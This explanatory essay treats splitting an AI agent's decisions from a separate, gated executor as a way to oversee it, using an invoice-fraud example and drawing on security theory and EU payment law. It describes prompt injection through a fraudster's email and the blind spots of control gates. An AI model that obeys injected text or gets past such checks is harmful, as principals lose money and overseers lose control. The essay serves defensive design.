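# Separating the party that decides from the system that executes, as a way to oversee AI agents

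## What separating decision from execution means

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf. It may send messages, edit files, book travel or move money. Its developers can give it direct access to the accounts and systems it acts on, or they can withhold that access and have a separate system carry out its instructions. Banks, securities firms and computer security engineers have divided work this way for decades, mostly with people or simple software making the decisions. Many engineers now propose the same division to keep AI agents under control. How much control it gives depends on details that are easiest to see in a small example.

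Suppose a manufacturer asks its AI agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €4,800. The agent opens the invoice, searches the company's mailbox for related messages and finds an email with new bank details. The email appears to come from the supplier, but a fraudster wrote it. This is an old fraud that works on human bookkeepers too. Against an AI agent, the fraudster can also use prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent mistakes for instructions.

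The manufacturer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the action happens. The agent is the decider, which chooses the action and expresses it in an instruction, a structured message with details such as the payee and the amount. The executor is the system that carries out the instruction, together with the party that runs that system, and it holds the access needed to do so (here, the ability to debit the manufacturer's bank account). There may be a gate between the decider and the executor, where software or a person tests the instruction and can refuse it. The fraud succeeds if the false account number gets from the email into the instruction and the instruction passes any gate.

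### One program, separate systems, separate parties

In the simplest arrangement, one program both decides and executes. For example, an agent that holds the login for a bank account picks the account number to pay and submits the payment itself, so a single failure is enough to lose the money.

With separate systems, the decider and executor are different pieces of software, though one party may own both. The manufacturer might run the agent on one server and keep the bank login in a small payment service on another. The payment service can compare each instruction with a list of known suppliers, or hold anything above €1,000 until a person reviews it. But the manufacturer sets up both systems, so it can loosen the checks whenever they become a nuisance, and if they fail, only the manufacturer loses money.

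When the parties are separate, the decider and the executor belong to different legal persons, each answerable for its own part. For example, a payment firm might run the agent and send instructions to the manufacturer's bank. Neither the firm nor its agent can switch off the bank's checks, and the bank may have to refund the manufacturer if it pays out wrongly. EU payment law already divides some payments between two firms in this way, and its dynamic linking rule ties the customer's approval to a specific amount and payee.

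### The split that tool-using models already have

Any language model that uses tools is separate from the system that executes its decisions, whether or not the developer chose that arrangement, because a language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that other software run a function such as sending an email. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own."

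The developer's application sends the model a request and a list of tools with the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a tool call, such as a call to a payment function with an amount and an account number filled in. The application runs the function and returns the result, and the model either calls another tool or finishes. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same flow in five steps, and its example tools include one that issues refunds for lost orders.

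For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the code. For most, the customer's application does, so the model may run on one company's machines and the payment code on another's. The two companies are still not separate parties in the sense above, because supplying a model does not make a company responsible for which invoices get paid.

This built-in split gives little oversight, because the standard executor runs whatever it receives. Anthropic describes the usual program as a loop that runs the requested tools and continues for as long as the model keeps requesting them. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation recommended a ready-made "tool runner" for most uses, which executes each tool automatically when the model calls it. In the invoice case, the fraudster's account number would pass through two pieces of software without being checked by either.

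According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action are separate events that need separate controls, and a system that passes the model's text straight to a tool as a command "has no governance at all, whatever its guardrails." This slightly overstates the case, because even such a system can keep a log, and its list of tools limits what the model can request. However, logging a €4,800 loss does not recover the money.

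Separating decision from execution lets developers put a gate between the two, or make one unnecessary. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. For example, a refund function can take no arguments if the developer's code supplies the order number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it can also improve security. If the agent can only write "pay invoice 1047", and the executor takes the account number from the manufacturer's supplier records, the email can't directly change which account is paid, and the fraudster would have to get the supplier records changed.

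### Where the idea comes from

An early and exact account of what a gate needs comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the work of an expert panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried that malicious users with legitimate accounts could write programs to get at other people's data. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be protected from tampering, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

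Anderson found that a Honeywell operating system of the day did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system did work on the user's behalf. The operating system also had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The size requirement is hard to meet for AI agents too. Many developers use a second language model to review the first one's commands, according to *Tether* (2026), but nobody can analyse a large language model completely.

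A reference monitor also checks only authority. It would stop the agent from opening the payroll file if the manufacturer had not allowed that, but it would not stop the €4,800 payment if the agent may pay listed suppliers and the fraudster's account is on the list. *Agenra* (2026) describes a modern monitor for AI agents that has the same limit, because a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor follows its rule correctly.

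*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, including separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different programs, organisations or individuals can hold the keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. The principle covers both separate systems and separate parties, and it also suggests how either can fail. If the agent takes the account number from the fraudulent email and a reviewer then checks the number against the same email, a single deception can get past both of them.

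Businesses had long practised something similar with people. David Clark and David Wilson described it as separation of duty in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial computer security. Military security was mainly concerned with secrecy, and commercial security with fraud and error. When a company buys goods, one employee authorises the order, another records that the goods arrived, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. An employee who handled every step could pay a friend for goods that never arrived. When different employees handle them, a false entry at one step won't match the records from the others unless the employees collude.

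Separation of duty has an advantage over a second signature because each person knows something different, but how much it helps depends on what they know. In the invoice fraud, the order, delivery note and invoice would all match because the debt is real. Only the account number is false, and to notice that, someone must have the supplier's old details or be willing to call the supplier and ask.

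### Doing and approving

Economists drew the line in another place. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why large corporations survive even though the managers who run them bear little of the gain or loss from their own decisions. They broke a decision into four steps:

- initiation, which means generating proposals;
- ratification, which means choosing the proposals that go ahead;
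- implementation, which means carrying them out;
- monitoring, which means measuring how the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly.

Organisations with this gap between managers and owners, they argued, protect the owners by keeping ratification and monitoring apart from initiation and implementation.

Fama and Jensen group initiation with implementation because organisations typically give both to the same people. The manager who proposes a factory also gets it built, while the board ratifies the plan and reviews the results. This grouping is a problem for the view that the important line is between deciding and executing. On this account, moving payment from the AI agent to a separate service achieves nothing if the service makes every payment the agent requests, because the service only implements the payments and nobody ratifies them.

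Fama and Jensen are right about which step provides the protection, but their argument doesn't make separate execution useless. A manager who bypasses the board risks dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, so most managers wait for approval even when they could go ahead without it. Nobody can dismiss or sue an AI agent in that sense. If the agent holds the bank login, only its own behaviour makes it wait, and that behaviour is what is in doubt. If only the executor holds the login, approval no longer depends on the agent's restraint. Separate execution is therefore a way to meet Anderson's requirement that the system invoke the gate every time.

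Fama and Jensen also explained when separation is not worthwhile. In what they called noncomplex organisations, the knowledge relevant to a decision sits with one or a few people and is hard to pass on, so anyone else would be approving decisions blindly. It is then more efficient for those few people to both manage and control decisions, and to hold most of the ownership, so that their mistakes cost them their own money. A family workshop is an example. Part of this reasoning applies to AI agents, since a checker without the relevant knowledge adds little but delay. However, the remedy does not work for an AI agent, because it cannot own a share of the business or bear a loss. The loss falls instead on the manufacturer, or on whichever company the law or a contract makes responsible.

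### Drexler's open agencies and Gwern's objection

In 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed "open agency" as the general model for using highly capable AI. It divides roles among people and separate AI systems. Generative models produce many alternative plans on request, and other systems criticise and compare them to help people select one. Task-specific agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within budgets and schedules, while further systems monitor the results and guide revisions. Much earlier writing on AI risk had instead imagined a single agent that forms its own plans, possibly in secret, and acts on them. In open agency, the plan has to exist in written form outside the model that produced it, because other components have to act on it. Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

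He thought, however, that a single agent could be both efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving a car. His model fits best where the equivalent human work takes many skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug, although he also mentioned a travel planner whose bounded task is to make reservations. He was describing roles, so one very capable AI model could in principle fill all of them. That would weaken the check, because an AI model that criticises its own plans is likely to miss some errors as critic for the same reason it missed them as planner.

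A commenter on Drexler's post *The Open Agency Model* doubted that a system of many parts would be easy to redirect, because corporations and totalitarian regimes also have many parts and their goals can be very hard to change. The commenter wanted an analysis of concrete architectures, which seems fair, since a list of roles is not enough to predict how any particular system will behave.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* had already given reasons to expect designs of this kind to lose out. It criticizes the "tool AI", a system that only supplies information while humans approve and carry out every action. Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which states that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If a human overseer takes up half the time a high-frequency trading algorithm needs to decide, improving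 the algorithm can at most double its speed, so competitors without the overseer will win. Overseers also lose their skill and eventually spoil more decisions than they correct. Gwern notes that in chess played by teams of humans and computers, human mistakes such as misclicks came to decide games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system will learn more efficiently if it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult outside sources. And an agent can always decline to act and do only what a tool does, so it should perform at least as well.

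Gwern's argument has held up as a forecast about the market. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. But the argument is against human approval of every action, and a gate need not involve a human. If the agent spends thirty seconds reading the manufacturer's mail and the payment service takes thirty milliseconds to check the supplier list, removing the check would save about a tenth of one per cent of the time. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes a prototype that treats a model's outputs as proposals and checks them against policy and the state of the system before executing them. The prototype blocked the unsafe requests in its benchmark, and its designers judged the method practical for automation that has to respond quickly. This is only one prototype,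 tested by its own designers, but the result is consistent with the estimate that a check adds little delay.

The argument from intelligence has less force against a gate than against a tool AI. Many of the actions on Gwern's list, such as choosing training data, take place inside the machine and need no access to anyone's bank account. Learning from experience doesn't require direct access either. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "Cartesian" for agents that split a learned model from the engineered software around it. In the paper's account, this split concerns how the system runs and can remain in place however developers train the model. The paper also identifies a drawback, which is that everything the model contributes has to pass through a narrow channel of text and tool calls. More integrated agents may cope better with tasks that need constant adjustment, but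 they would be harder to constrain or audit.

Some of the pressure Gwern describes therefore remains, as pressure to loosen the gate. A gate that delays legitimate payments costs its owner money, and an owner who controls both systems can loosen it quickly. This is harder when different parties control the two systems, because the party that wants speed does not control the checks.

### When a split helps, and how to tell

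A separate executor is useful only if it can catch bad instructions. It needs enough information to assess an instruction and the power to refuse it, and the party that runs it has to bear some consequence for letting a bad one through.

Seeing enough is often the hardest of these. The manufacturer's bank sees an amount, an account number and perhaps a name. It does not see the email, and it may not know that the supplier has used another account for ten years. Software gates have the same problem. According to *Kairos* (2026), monitors placed where an agent hands over its tool calls see only the actions that the agent declares. Whether an action is legitimate often depends on where its contents came from and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block will therefore either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through. A decision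 that was justified when the agent made it may also no longer be valid when the executor acts, as *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out, for example because someone at the manufacturer has since paid the invoice by hand.

A gate can exist formally but lack the power to refuse. For example, a bank may have a duty to execute a payment that its customer has properly authorised, and a payment service may have a setting that turns refusals into warnings.

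Consequences can include a refund, a fine or the loss of a licence. When one company owns both systems, it bears the whole loss, so it has good reason to build the gate carefully. But the same people also want invoices paid on time, and no outsider makes them accept the delays that careful checks cause. A bank that must refund its customer has a reason to check payments more carefully. It may also refuse too many legitimate payments, since it earns very little from each one.

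Whether oversight has become easier is a separate question, and "easier" has to be defined in terms an outsider can check. Four things meet that standard. None of them concerns how good the agent's decisions are, since an agent behind an excellent gate may be fooled by emails as often as before.

Actions can be read if someone other than the decider can tell from the instruction what will happen, as with "Pay €4,800 to this account." The agent's explanation of why it chose the action may not be reliable. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a model's written reasoning may be a plausible story composed after the fact. Actions can be stopped if there is time between the instruction and its irreversible effect, and someone able to use that time. The gate should be judged by how many bad instructions it blocks and how many good ones it blocks by mistake. Losses are bounded if the principal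 can state the worst case in advance. This requires a limit on total payments as well as on each payment, because fifty payments of €4,800 would all pass a limit of €5,000 per payment.

Responsibility can be assigned if it is clear who must repay lost money or answer for the loss. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends attaching every act to a written policy and to a human who answers for it. With a single owner, it is usually clear that the manufacturer bears the €4,800 loss unless it can recover the money from the fraudster. Adding a second party may give the manufacturer someone to claim against, but the payment firm and the bank may each maintain that the other should have noticed the new account number.

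## How PSD2 splits a payment between an initiating firm and the bank

EU law has rules for disputes of this kind because some payments already pass through two firms. The rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). It covers payment initiation services, in which one firm sends a payment order for a customer and the customer's bank executes it. Online shops use these firms to take money directly from a buyer's bank account without a card, and companies can use them to pay invoices from their accounting software.

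The example is again the manufacturer's €4,800 invoice, but with a human bookkeeper instead of the AI agent. PSD2's main check is that a person approves the payment. Whether an AI agent can take that person's place is a separate question.

### The route of one payment

The payment goes through four steps:

1. The bookkeeper chooses the invoice in the payment firm's software and gives explicit consent to the payment. The instruction contains the amount and the payee's account number.
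2. The firm contacts the manufacturer's bank and identifies itself, as it must do every time it initiates a payment.
3. The bookkeeper authenticates, usually in the bank's own app. Strong customer authentication takes at least two independent elements from three categories: something only the user knows (such as a password), something only the user has (such as a phone) and something the user is (such as a fingerprint). The elements have to be independent so that a thief who gets hold of one does not thereby get the other.
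4. The bank executes the payment and gives the firm the information it has about it. The money must reach the payee's bank by the end of the next business day.

Article 66 restricts what the firm may do. It may never hold the payer's funds, and it may not change the amount, the payee or anything else about the payment. It may not store sensitive payment data, ask for data it doesn't need or use the data for anything other than the service the customer asked for. A firm that never holds the money can't lose it in a bankruptcy. But a dishonest or hacked firm could still try to change the amount despite the ban, so the bank needs a way to notice.

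The bank can't insist on a contract with the initiating firm before accepting its instructions. It must give those instructions the same timing, priority and charges as orders directly from the customer, unless it has objective reasons to treat them differently. Without these rules, a bank could shut out a competitor by declining to sign a contract or by processing its payments slowly. But they also mean the bank doesn't choose which firms send it instructions.

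Article 68 lets the bank deny a firm access to an account only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access by that firm. The bank has to tell the customer, report the incident to the regulator immediately and restore access once the reasons no longer exist. These conditions make it hard for a bank to use security as a pretext for shutting a firm out. They also don't seem to let the bank block a firm that honestly passes on payments its customers were tricked into approving, since the firm itself has done nothing fraudulent.

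The bank also has limited room to refuse a single payment. Under Article 79, it may not refuse an authorised order that meets all the conditions in the customer's contract, unless another law prohibits the payment. Once the bookkeeper has consented to the firm initiating the payment, Article 80 prevents her from revoking it unless the providers and the payee agree. The best time to stop the €4,800 payment is therefore before she approves it.

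In Fama and Jensen's terms, the firm initiates the payment, the payer ratifies it and the bank implements it. Before implementing it, the bank mainly checks whether the payer really approved this payment. It has little power to decide whether the payment is a good idea.

### Dynamic linking

A password and a fingerprint show who is approving something, but not what they are approving. With these alone, a dishonest firm could have the bookkeeper authenticate for a payment of €4,800 and then send the bank an order for €8,400. Article 97 of PSD2 therefore requires dynamic linking for remote electronic payments, including those made through an initiating firm.

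The details are in *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389. Article 5 has four requirements:

- The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code must be specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to that original amount and payee.
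- Any change to the amount or the payee must make the code invalid.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. In one common design, the bookkeeper's phone holds a secret key and calculates the code from three inputs:

code = f(secret key, amount, payee's account number)

The function f is cryptographic, so changing the amount changes the code unpredictably, and nobody can work out the right code without the key. The bank, which also has the key, repeats the calculation using the details of the order it is about to execute and pays only if the codes match.

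Suppose the bookkeeper approves €4,800 and the firm then changes the order to €8,400. The bank calculates the code for €8,400, finds that it differs from the code the phone produced for €4,800, and rejects the order. It does so whether the change came from a thief inside the firm or a software bug that swapped two digits. The check is unusually reliable because the bank doesn't need to know what the invoice was for or whether €8,400 is a reasonable price.

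However, if the firm changes the amount to €8,400 before the bookkeeper authenticates, the bank's app shows her that figure and the code she generates is valid for it. The only protection left is that she may read the screen and notice that the amount doesn't match the invoice. She has a fair chance of noticing a changed amount, because she has the correct figure in front of her.

Her chances are worse with an account number. In the invoice fraud, she copies the account number from the fraudster's email into the payment firm's software. The app shows €4,800 and the fraudster's account number. She checks the number against the email, sees that it matches, and approves. The code is correct for that amount and payee, and it stays correct because nobody changes either afterwards. Dynamic linking ensures that the bank executes the payment the payer approved, but it doesn't protect a payer who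 approved the wrong account.

PSD2 also gave banks little reason to check anything beyond the account number. Under Article 88, a payment that follows the account number counts as correctly executed as far as the payee is concerned. Even if the customer supplies extra information, such as the payee's name, the bank is liable only for following the number. A bank that sent €4,800 to the fraudster's account on an order naming the supplier would therefore have executed the order correctly.

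### Checking the name on the account

Verification of payee is a response to this problem. The payer enters the payee's name and account number, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they match. If they don't, the payer gets a warning before authorising the payment. If the name is nearly right, the payer's bank shows the payer the name on the account. Banks in the euro area have had to make this check on euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

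In the invoice fraud, the bookkeeper enters the supplier's name with the fraudster's account number. The fraudster's bank replies that the account belongs to someone else, and she sees a warning before any money leaves. The check works because the fraudster's bank never saw the email and has a record of who holds the account, which the payment firm and the manufacturer's bank lack.

The check doesn't stop every fraud. The bookkeeper can ignore the warning, and a fraudster can prepare her for it by writing that a sister company now collects the supplier's payments. If she then enters the sister company's name, and the fraudster has opened an account in that name, the check reports a match. It verifies only who holds the account and can't establish whether the manufacturer owes the holder money.

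The Portugal Brief reports that the Bank of Portugal's service checked 404 million payments in its first year. That figure shows how easily banks can run this kind of check on a large scale, but not how many payers heeded a warning or how much fraud the check prevented.

The 2024 EU regulation that introduced the check also requires an initiating firm that supplies the payee's details itself, as it might when collecting payments for an online shop, to make sure they are correct. A firm working for a shop should be able to do this, because it knows the shop and can verify the shop's account once, before any customer pays. This is much harder for a firm that takes account numbers from invoices sent by strangers.

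### Who bears the loss

PSD2 treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it, and most of the consequences depend on that. Suppose an intruder in the payment firm's systems manages to send €4,800 from the manufacturer's account in a payment that the bookkeeper never approved. She notices it on Tuesday and tells the bank. (She has to report it without undue delay, and at the latest 13 months after the debit.)

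Under Article 73, the bank must refund the €4,800 immediately, and by the end of Wednesday at the latest. It can't send the manufacturer to the payment firm instead, even if it is sure the firm was at fault. The bank may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects fraud, and it must report that suspicion in writing to the national authority.

The bank can then seek compensation from the payment firm. If the firm is liable, it must compensate the bank immediately on request. The firm bears the burden of proving that, within its own part of the process, the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical breakdown or other deficiency. If it can't, it pays the bank €4,800. Neither the manufacturer nor the bank has then lost money, and the firm has to try to recover it from the intruder. If the firm proves that its part was sound, the bank bears the loss unless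 it can recover the money from someone else.

The burden of proof matters because neither the bank nor the manufacturer can see inside the firm's systems. If they had to prove what went wrong there, the firm could win by keeping poor records. Under Articles 72 and 73, poor records count against the firm, so it has a financial reason to log every instruction and approval. To get a licence, an initiating firm must also hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee, which makes it more likely that the bank can collect.

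Article 90 sets up much the same chain for payments that the customer did authorise but that went wrong. If a fault at the firm sends the €4,800 astray, the bank refunds the manufacturer. The firm has to prove that the bank received the order and that it handled its own part correctly, and it compensates the bank if it is liable. Article 92 adds a general right of recourse between providers, including cases where one of them failed to use strong customer authentication. These articles contain no formula for dividing a loss when both the firm and the bank were at fault, for instance if the firm altered the amount and the bank failed to check the code. The two would have to settle the division between themselves or in court, but the manufacturer would not have to wait for the outcome.

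Under Article 74, the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss when someone uses a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument. A customer who acted fraudulently, or who broke the security obligations intentionally or through gross negligence, bears the whole loss. If the bank did not require strong customer authentication, the customer bears nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

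Banks had sometimes cited gross negligence as a reason not to refund customers at all. The Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026) describes a woman selling something online who followed a link from a supposed buyer and typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website. The thief took about €700. Her Polish bank refused a refund because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled in October 2026 that the bank had to refund her first and could then claim the money back if it proved gross negligence. This sequence matters in practice because whoever is waiting for the money has to spend time and legal fees pursuing it.

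PSD2 lets business customers agree with their provider to drop some of these rules, including those on the burden of proof and the payer's share of the loss. The example assumes that the manufacturer has kept them.

None of this helps the manufacturer much in the original fraud. The bookkeeper consented to pay the account number in the email, and the bank paid that account, so the payment was authorised and correctly executed. The bank must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If it fails, it must give the manufacturer, on written request, the relevant information it has for a legal claim. Unless the bank neglected the name check, the manufacturer bears whatever part of the €4,800 isn't recovered, and neither the bank nor the payment firm loses anything. The liability chain therefore gives them little reason to look for this kind of fraud.

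### What the fraud figures show

The latest joint figures from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB) cover the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Payment fraud there totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023 (EBA, 2025). The 2024 total was about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) gives losses of about €2.2 billion for credit transfers (the type of payment in the invoice example), up 16%, and about €1.3 billion for cards, up 29%. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* gives €2.5 billion for transfers because it counts the value of the fraudulent payments rather than the losses.

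Some national figures are more recent. In Ireland, fraudulent payments rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million (The Irish Times, *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m*, 2026). Austria's central bank, the OeNB (2026), counted €50.8 million in fraud in the first half of 2026, up from €45.2 million a year earlier but down from €70 million in the second half of 2025.

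The evidence that strong customer authentication reduces fraud is better for cards than for transfers. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA ECB joint report on payment fraud data* (2024) summarises an earlier edition of the joint report, which found that strongly authenticated payments generally had lower fraud rates than others, especially among card payments. At the time, strong authentication covered around 77% of credit transfers by value. In the 2024 data, card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law does not require strong authentication. This suggests that authentication helps, but it may not explain the whole gap, since sellers abroad differ in other ways too.

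For credit transfers, the effect of strong authentication on fraud was "less clear" in the 2024 data, according to the press release published by Banque de France. One plausible reason is that PSD2 allows exemptions for low-risk payments, so the payments without strong authentication include many that were unlikely to be fraudulent. Another is that strong authentication can't stop a fraud in which the real customer authenticates, and the press release reports that fraudsters increasingly manipulate legitimate users into doing that.

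The split of fraud losses between users and banks fits this explanation. *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reports that users bore around 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, and attributes this to scams where the user had technically authorised the payment. If most of the losses had come from unauthorised payments, the refund rules would have shifted more of the losses to banks.

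These figures provide very little evidence about whether it helps to have one firm initiate a payment and another execute it. The headline numbers don't separate payments made through initiating firms from those that customers make directly with their bank. The ECB does chart "remotely initiated" payments, but PSD2 defines a remote payment as one made over the internet or through another device for communicating at a distance, and most of those involve no initiating firm.

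Even a separate fraud rate for initiated payments would be hard to interpret. Many of these payments go to online shops that the initiating firm has vetted, so they might show less fraud than ordinary transfers for that reason alone. A fair test would compare payments made with and without the initiating firm that are similar in size, payee and customer. Strong authentication applies to both groups, so its success with cards is not evidence that the split reduces fraud.

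### The Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace much of PSD2 with a third directive and a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, which Parliament announced in *Payment services deal*. The final compromise text, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), followed in April. In May, the chair of Parliament's economic committee said she would recommend accepting it without amendments.

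The regulation was not yet law on 5 December 2026. In *Two EU sites, two clocks*, the payments writer Berryman (2026) found from the Council's records that the Council adopted its formal position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Executive Digest's *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso por burlas e levantamento de dinheiro* (2026) reported that Parliament's economic committee approved the new rules on 1 December. The full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December.

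Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its version of the name check will apply after 27 months, according to The Portugal Brief. If it enters into force in January 2027, those dates would be about October 2028 and April 2029. PSD2's refund and recourse rules remain in place until the new rules apply.

Several of the changes relate to the weaknesses above. The name check, which now covers only euro transfers, will extend to all credit transfers, and a bank that applies it wrongly will have to refund the money without delay.

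Customers will be able to set a maximum for each payment or for total spending over a period, and the bank may not change these limits on its own. When a customer raises a limit through an app or by phone, the new limit takes effect only after a delay, four hours by default. The customer can shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change is also subject to the delay. Under PSD2, the payer and the bank may agree on spending limits, but neither has to. The new right is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on the bank's agreement and the delay gives a deceived customer time to realise what is happening.

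The regulation also creates a refund for one kind of authorised payment. If a fraudster poses as a consumer's own bank, using a channel that appears to belong to the bank, and manipulates the consumer into paying, the bank must refund the full amount. The consumer must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal in writing. It can refuse if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the consumer. This refund is therefore slower and less certain than the one for unauthorised payments, but it gives banks a reason to look for some frauds by making them pay for losses they could previously leave to their customers.

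The manufacturer would not get this refund, because it is a business, not a consumer, and the fraudster posed as its supplier, not its bank. The parts of the regulation that would help most with the €4,800 invoice are the wider name check and the payment limits, though the name check helps only if the bookkeeper heeds the warning.

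## When the instruction comes from an AI agent

Suppose the manufacturer now replaces the bookkeeper with its AI agent. The agent reads the €4,800 invoice, picks an account number and sends the instruction through the payment firm. The bank asks for strong customer authentication, which the agent has no good way to provide. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a review of UK and EU rules by the law firm Freshfields, explains that this authentication assumes a human who types a PIN, gives a fingerprint or answers a phone notification. No current rule explicitly provides for anything else.

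The manufacturer could try to get around this by copying the password and the secret key, which are both data, into the agent's memory and letting the agent authenticate alone. But the two elements would no longer be independent, because anyone who took over the agent would have both. Dynamic linking would also become pointless, since the agent would generate a valid code for whatever amount and payee it had chosen.

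That leaves two workable arrangements. A person can approve each payment or give the agent standing permission, which covers a class of future payments in advance, within limits such as amount, payee and expiry. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes both options in its guidance for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

If a person approves each payment, PSD2 works much as before. The agent prepares the payment, and the bookkeeper authenticates in the bank's app, which shows her the amount and the payee. However, she is less able to notice a mistake. When she entered payments herself, she had the invoice in front of her. Now she may have only the agent's summary, and if the agent took the account number from the fraudster's email, the summary will match what the app shows. Approving each payment also saves less work than the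 manufacturer hoped, and a bookkeeper with forty payments to approve may stop reading them.

Standing permission avoids this routine work, and PSD2 already allows part of it. Under Article 64, a payer can consent to a series of payments and later withdraw that consent, after which any further payment in the series counts as unauthorised. Authentication is the harder part, because dynamic linking requires a specific amount and payee, and someone who gives permission for next month's invoices knows neither. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets banks skip strong authentication in certain cases, and three of them are relevant here:

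- repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, once the payer has authenticated the first;
- payments to a list of trusted payees, which the payer has to authenticate to create or change;
- payments by businesses through dedicated corporate systems that the national authority considers at least as secure.

The first exemption suits rent but not invoices, which vary. The second suits regular suppliers. It also gives some protection against the invoice fraud, because the fraudster's new account isn't on the list and a payment to it would still need a person. The third could cover everything the manufacturer's agent does, but only if the bank offers such a system.

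Freshfields describes other ways to fit an agent into the rules. A provider can issue the agent a token, a piece of data that shows that the customer authenticated earlier and works only for a limited time and purpose. Or the customer can load an "AI wallet" with a fixed sum that the agent may spend without further approval.

### Variable recurring payments

The UK already has a form of standing permission in everyday use. The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* describes a variable recurring payment as one that an authorised payment firm makes from a customer's bank account within agreed limits. It works as follows:

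1. The payment firm sends the bank a proposed permission, with a maximum for each payment, a maximum total for a period such as a month, and often an expiry date. The permission can also name the account that will receive the money.
2. The customer reviews the limits and authenticates with the bank once.
3. For each later payment, the firm sends an instruction that refers to the permission. The bank compares the instruction with the limits and rejects it if it exceeds any of them.
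4. The customer can cancel the permission at any time.

The bank's check is the same whether the payment firm's software is a simple timer or a large language model. The bank only needs to know whether the amount is allowed, not how the firm chose it. This makes the check easy to test, and a fraudster can't use an email to make the bank's software skip it.

According to the FCA's *Open banking*, variable recurring payments make up 16% of all transactions in open banking, the system that gives licensed firms access to customers' bank accounts. The Payments Association puts the share at just over 15%. Open banking has more than 16 million UK users, and the number of payments made through it grew by 53% in a year, so banks can clearly enforce limits like these on a large scale. The figures don't show how many of the payments came from AI agents or how often the limits stopped a bad payment.

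Many of these payments have also been low-risk, because they move money between a customer's own accounts. The version for paying businesses is newer, and its first uses are bills from utilities, financial firms and government bodies. The FCA's *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025) forecast the first live payments for early 2026, under a scheme run by the UK Payments Initiative. Utilities are easy to verify in advance, but an agent that pays any supplier who sends an invoice needs a much broader permission.

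### Signed mandates

A bank that checks only numerical limits can't tell what a payment is for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is designed to supply that information for online shopping. It uses mandates, which are digital documents signed with a cryptographic key. Altering a signed mandate makes its signature invalid, so the change can be detected.

In Google's original design, an intent mandate records what the user asked for, and a cart mandate records what the agent is about to buy, including the items and the price. The merchant signs the cart to commit to those terms. If the user is present, they review and sign the cart too. If the user will be away, they sign the intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets them. A third document, the payment mandate, shows the card network or bank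 that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

For example, suppose a user asks for two concert tickets on Saturday for under €150, and the agent buys two for Sunday at €140. A bank that could check only the €150 limit would find nothing wrong. Someone who has both mandates can see that the agent bought tickets for the wrong day, and the mandates give the user signed evidence for a dispute with the agent's provider.

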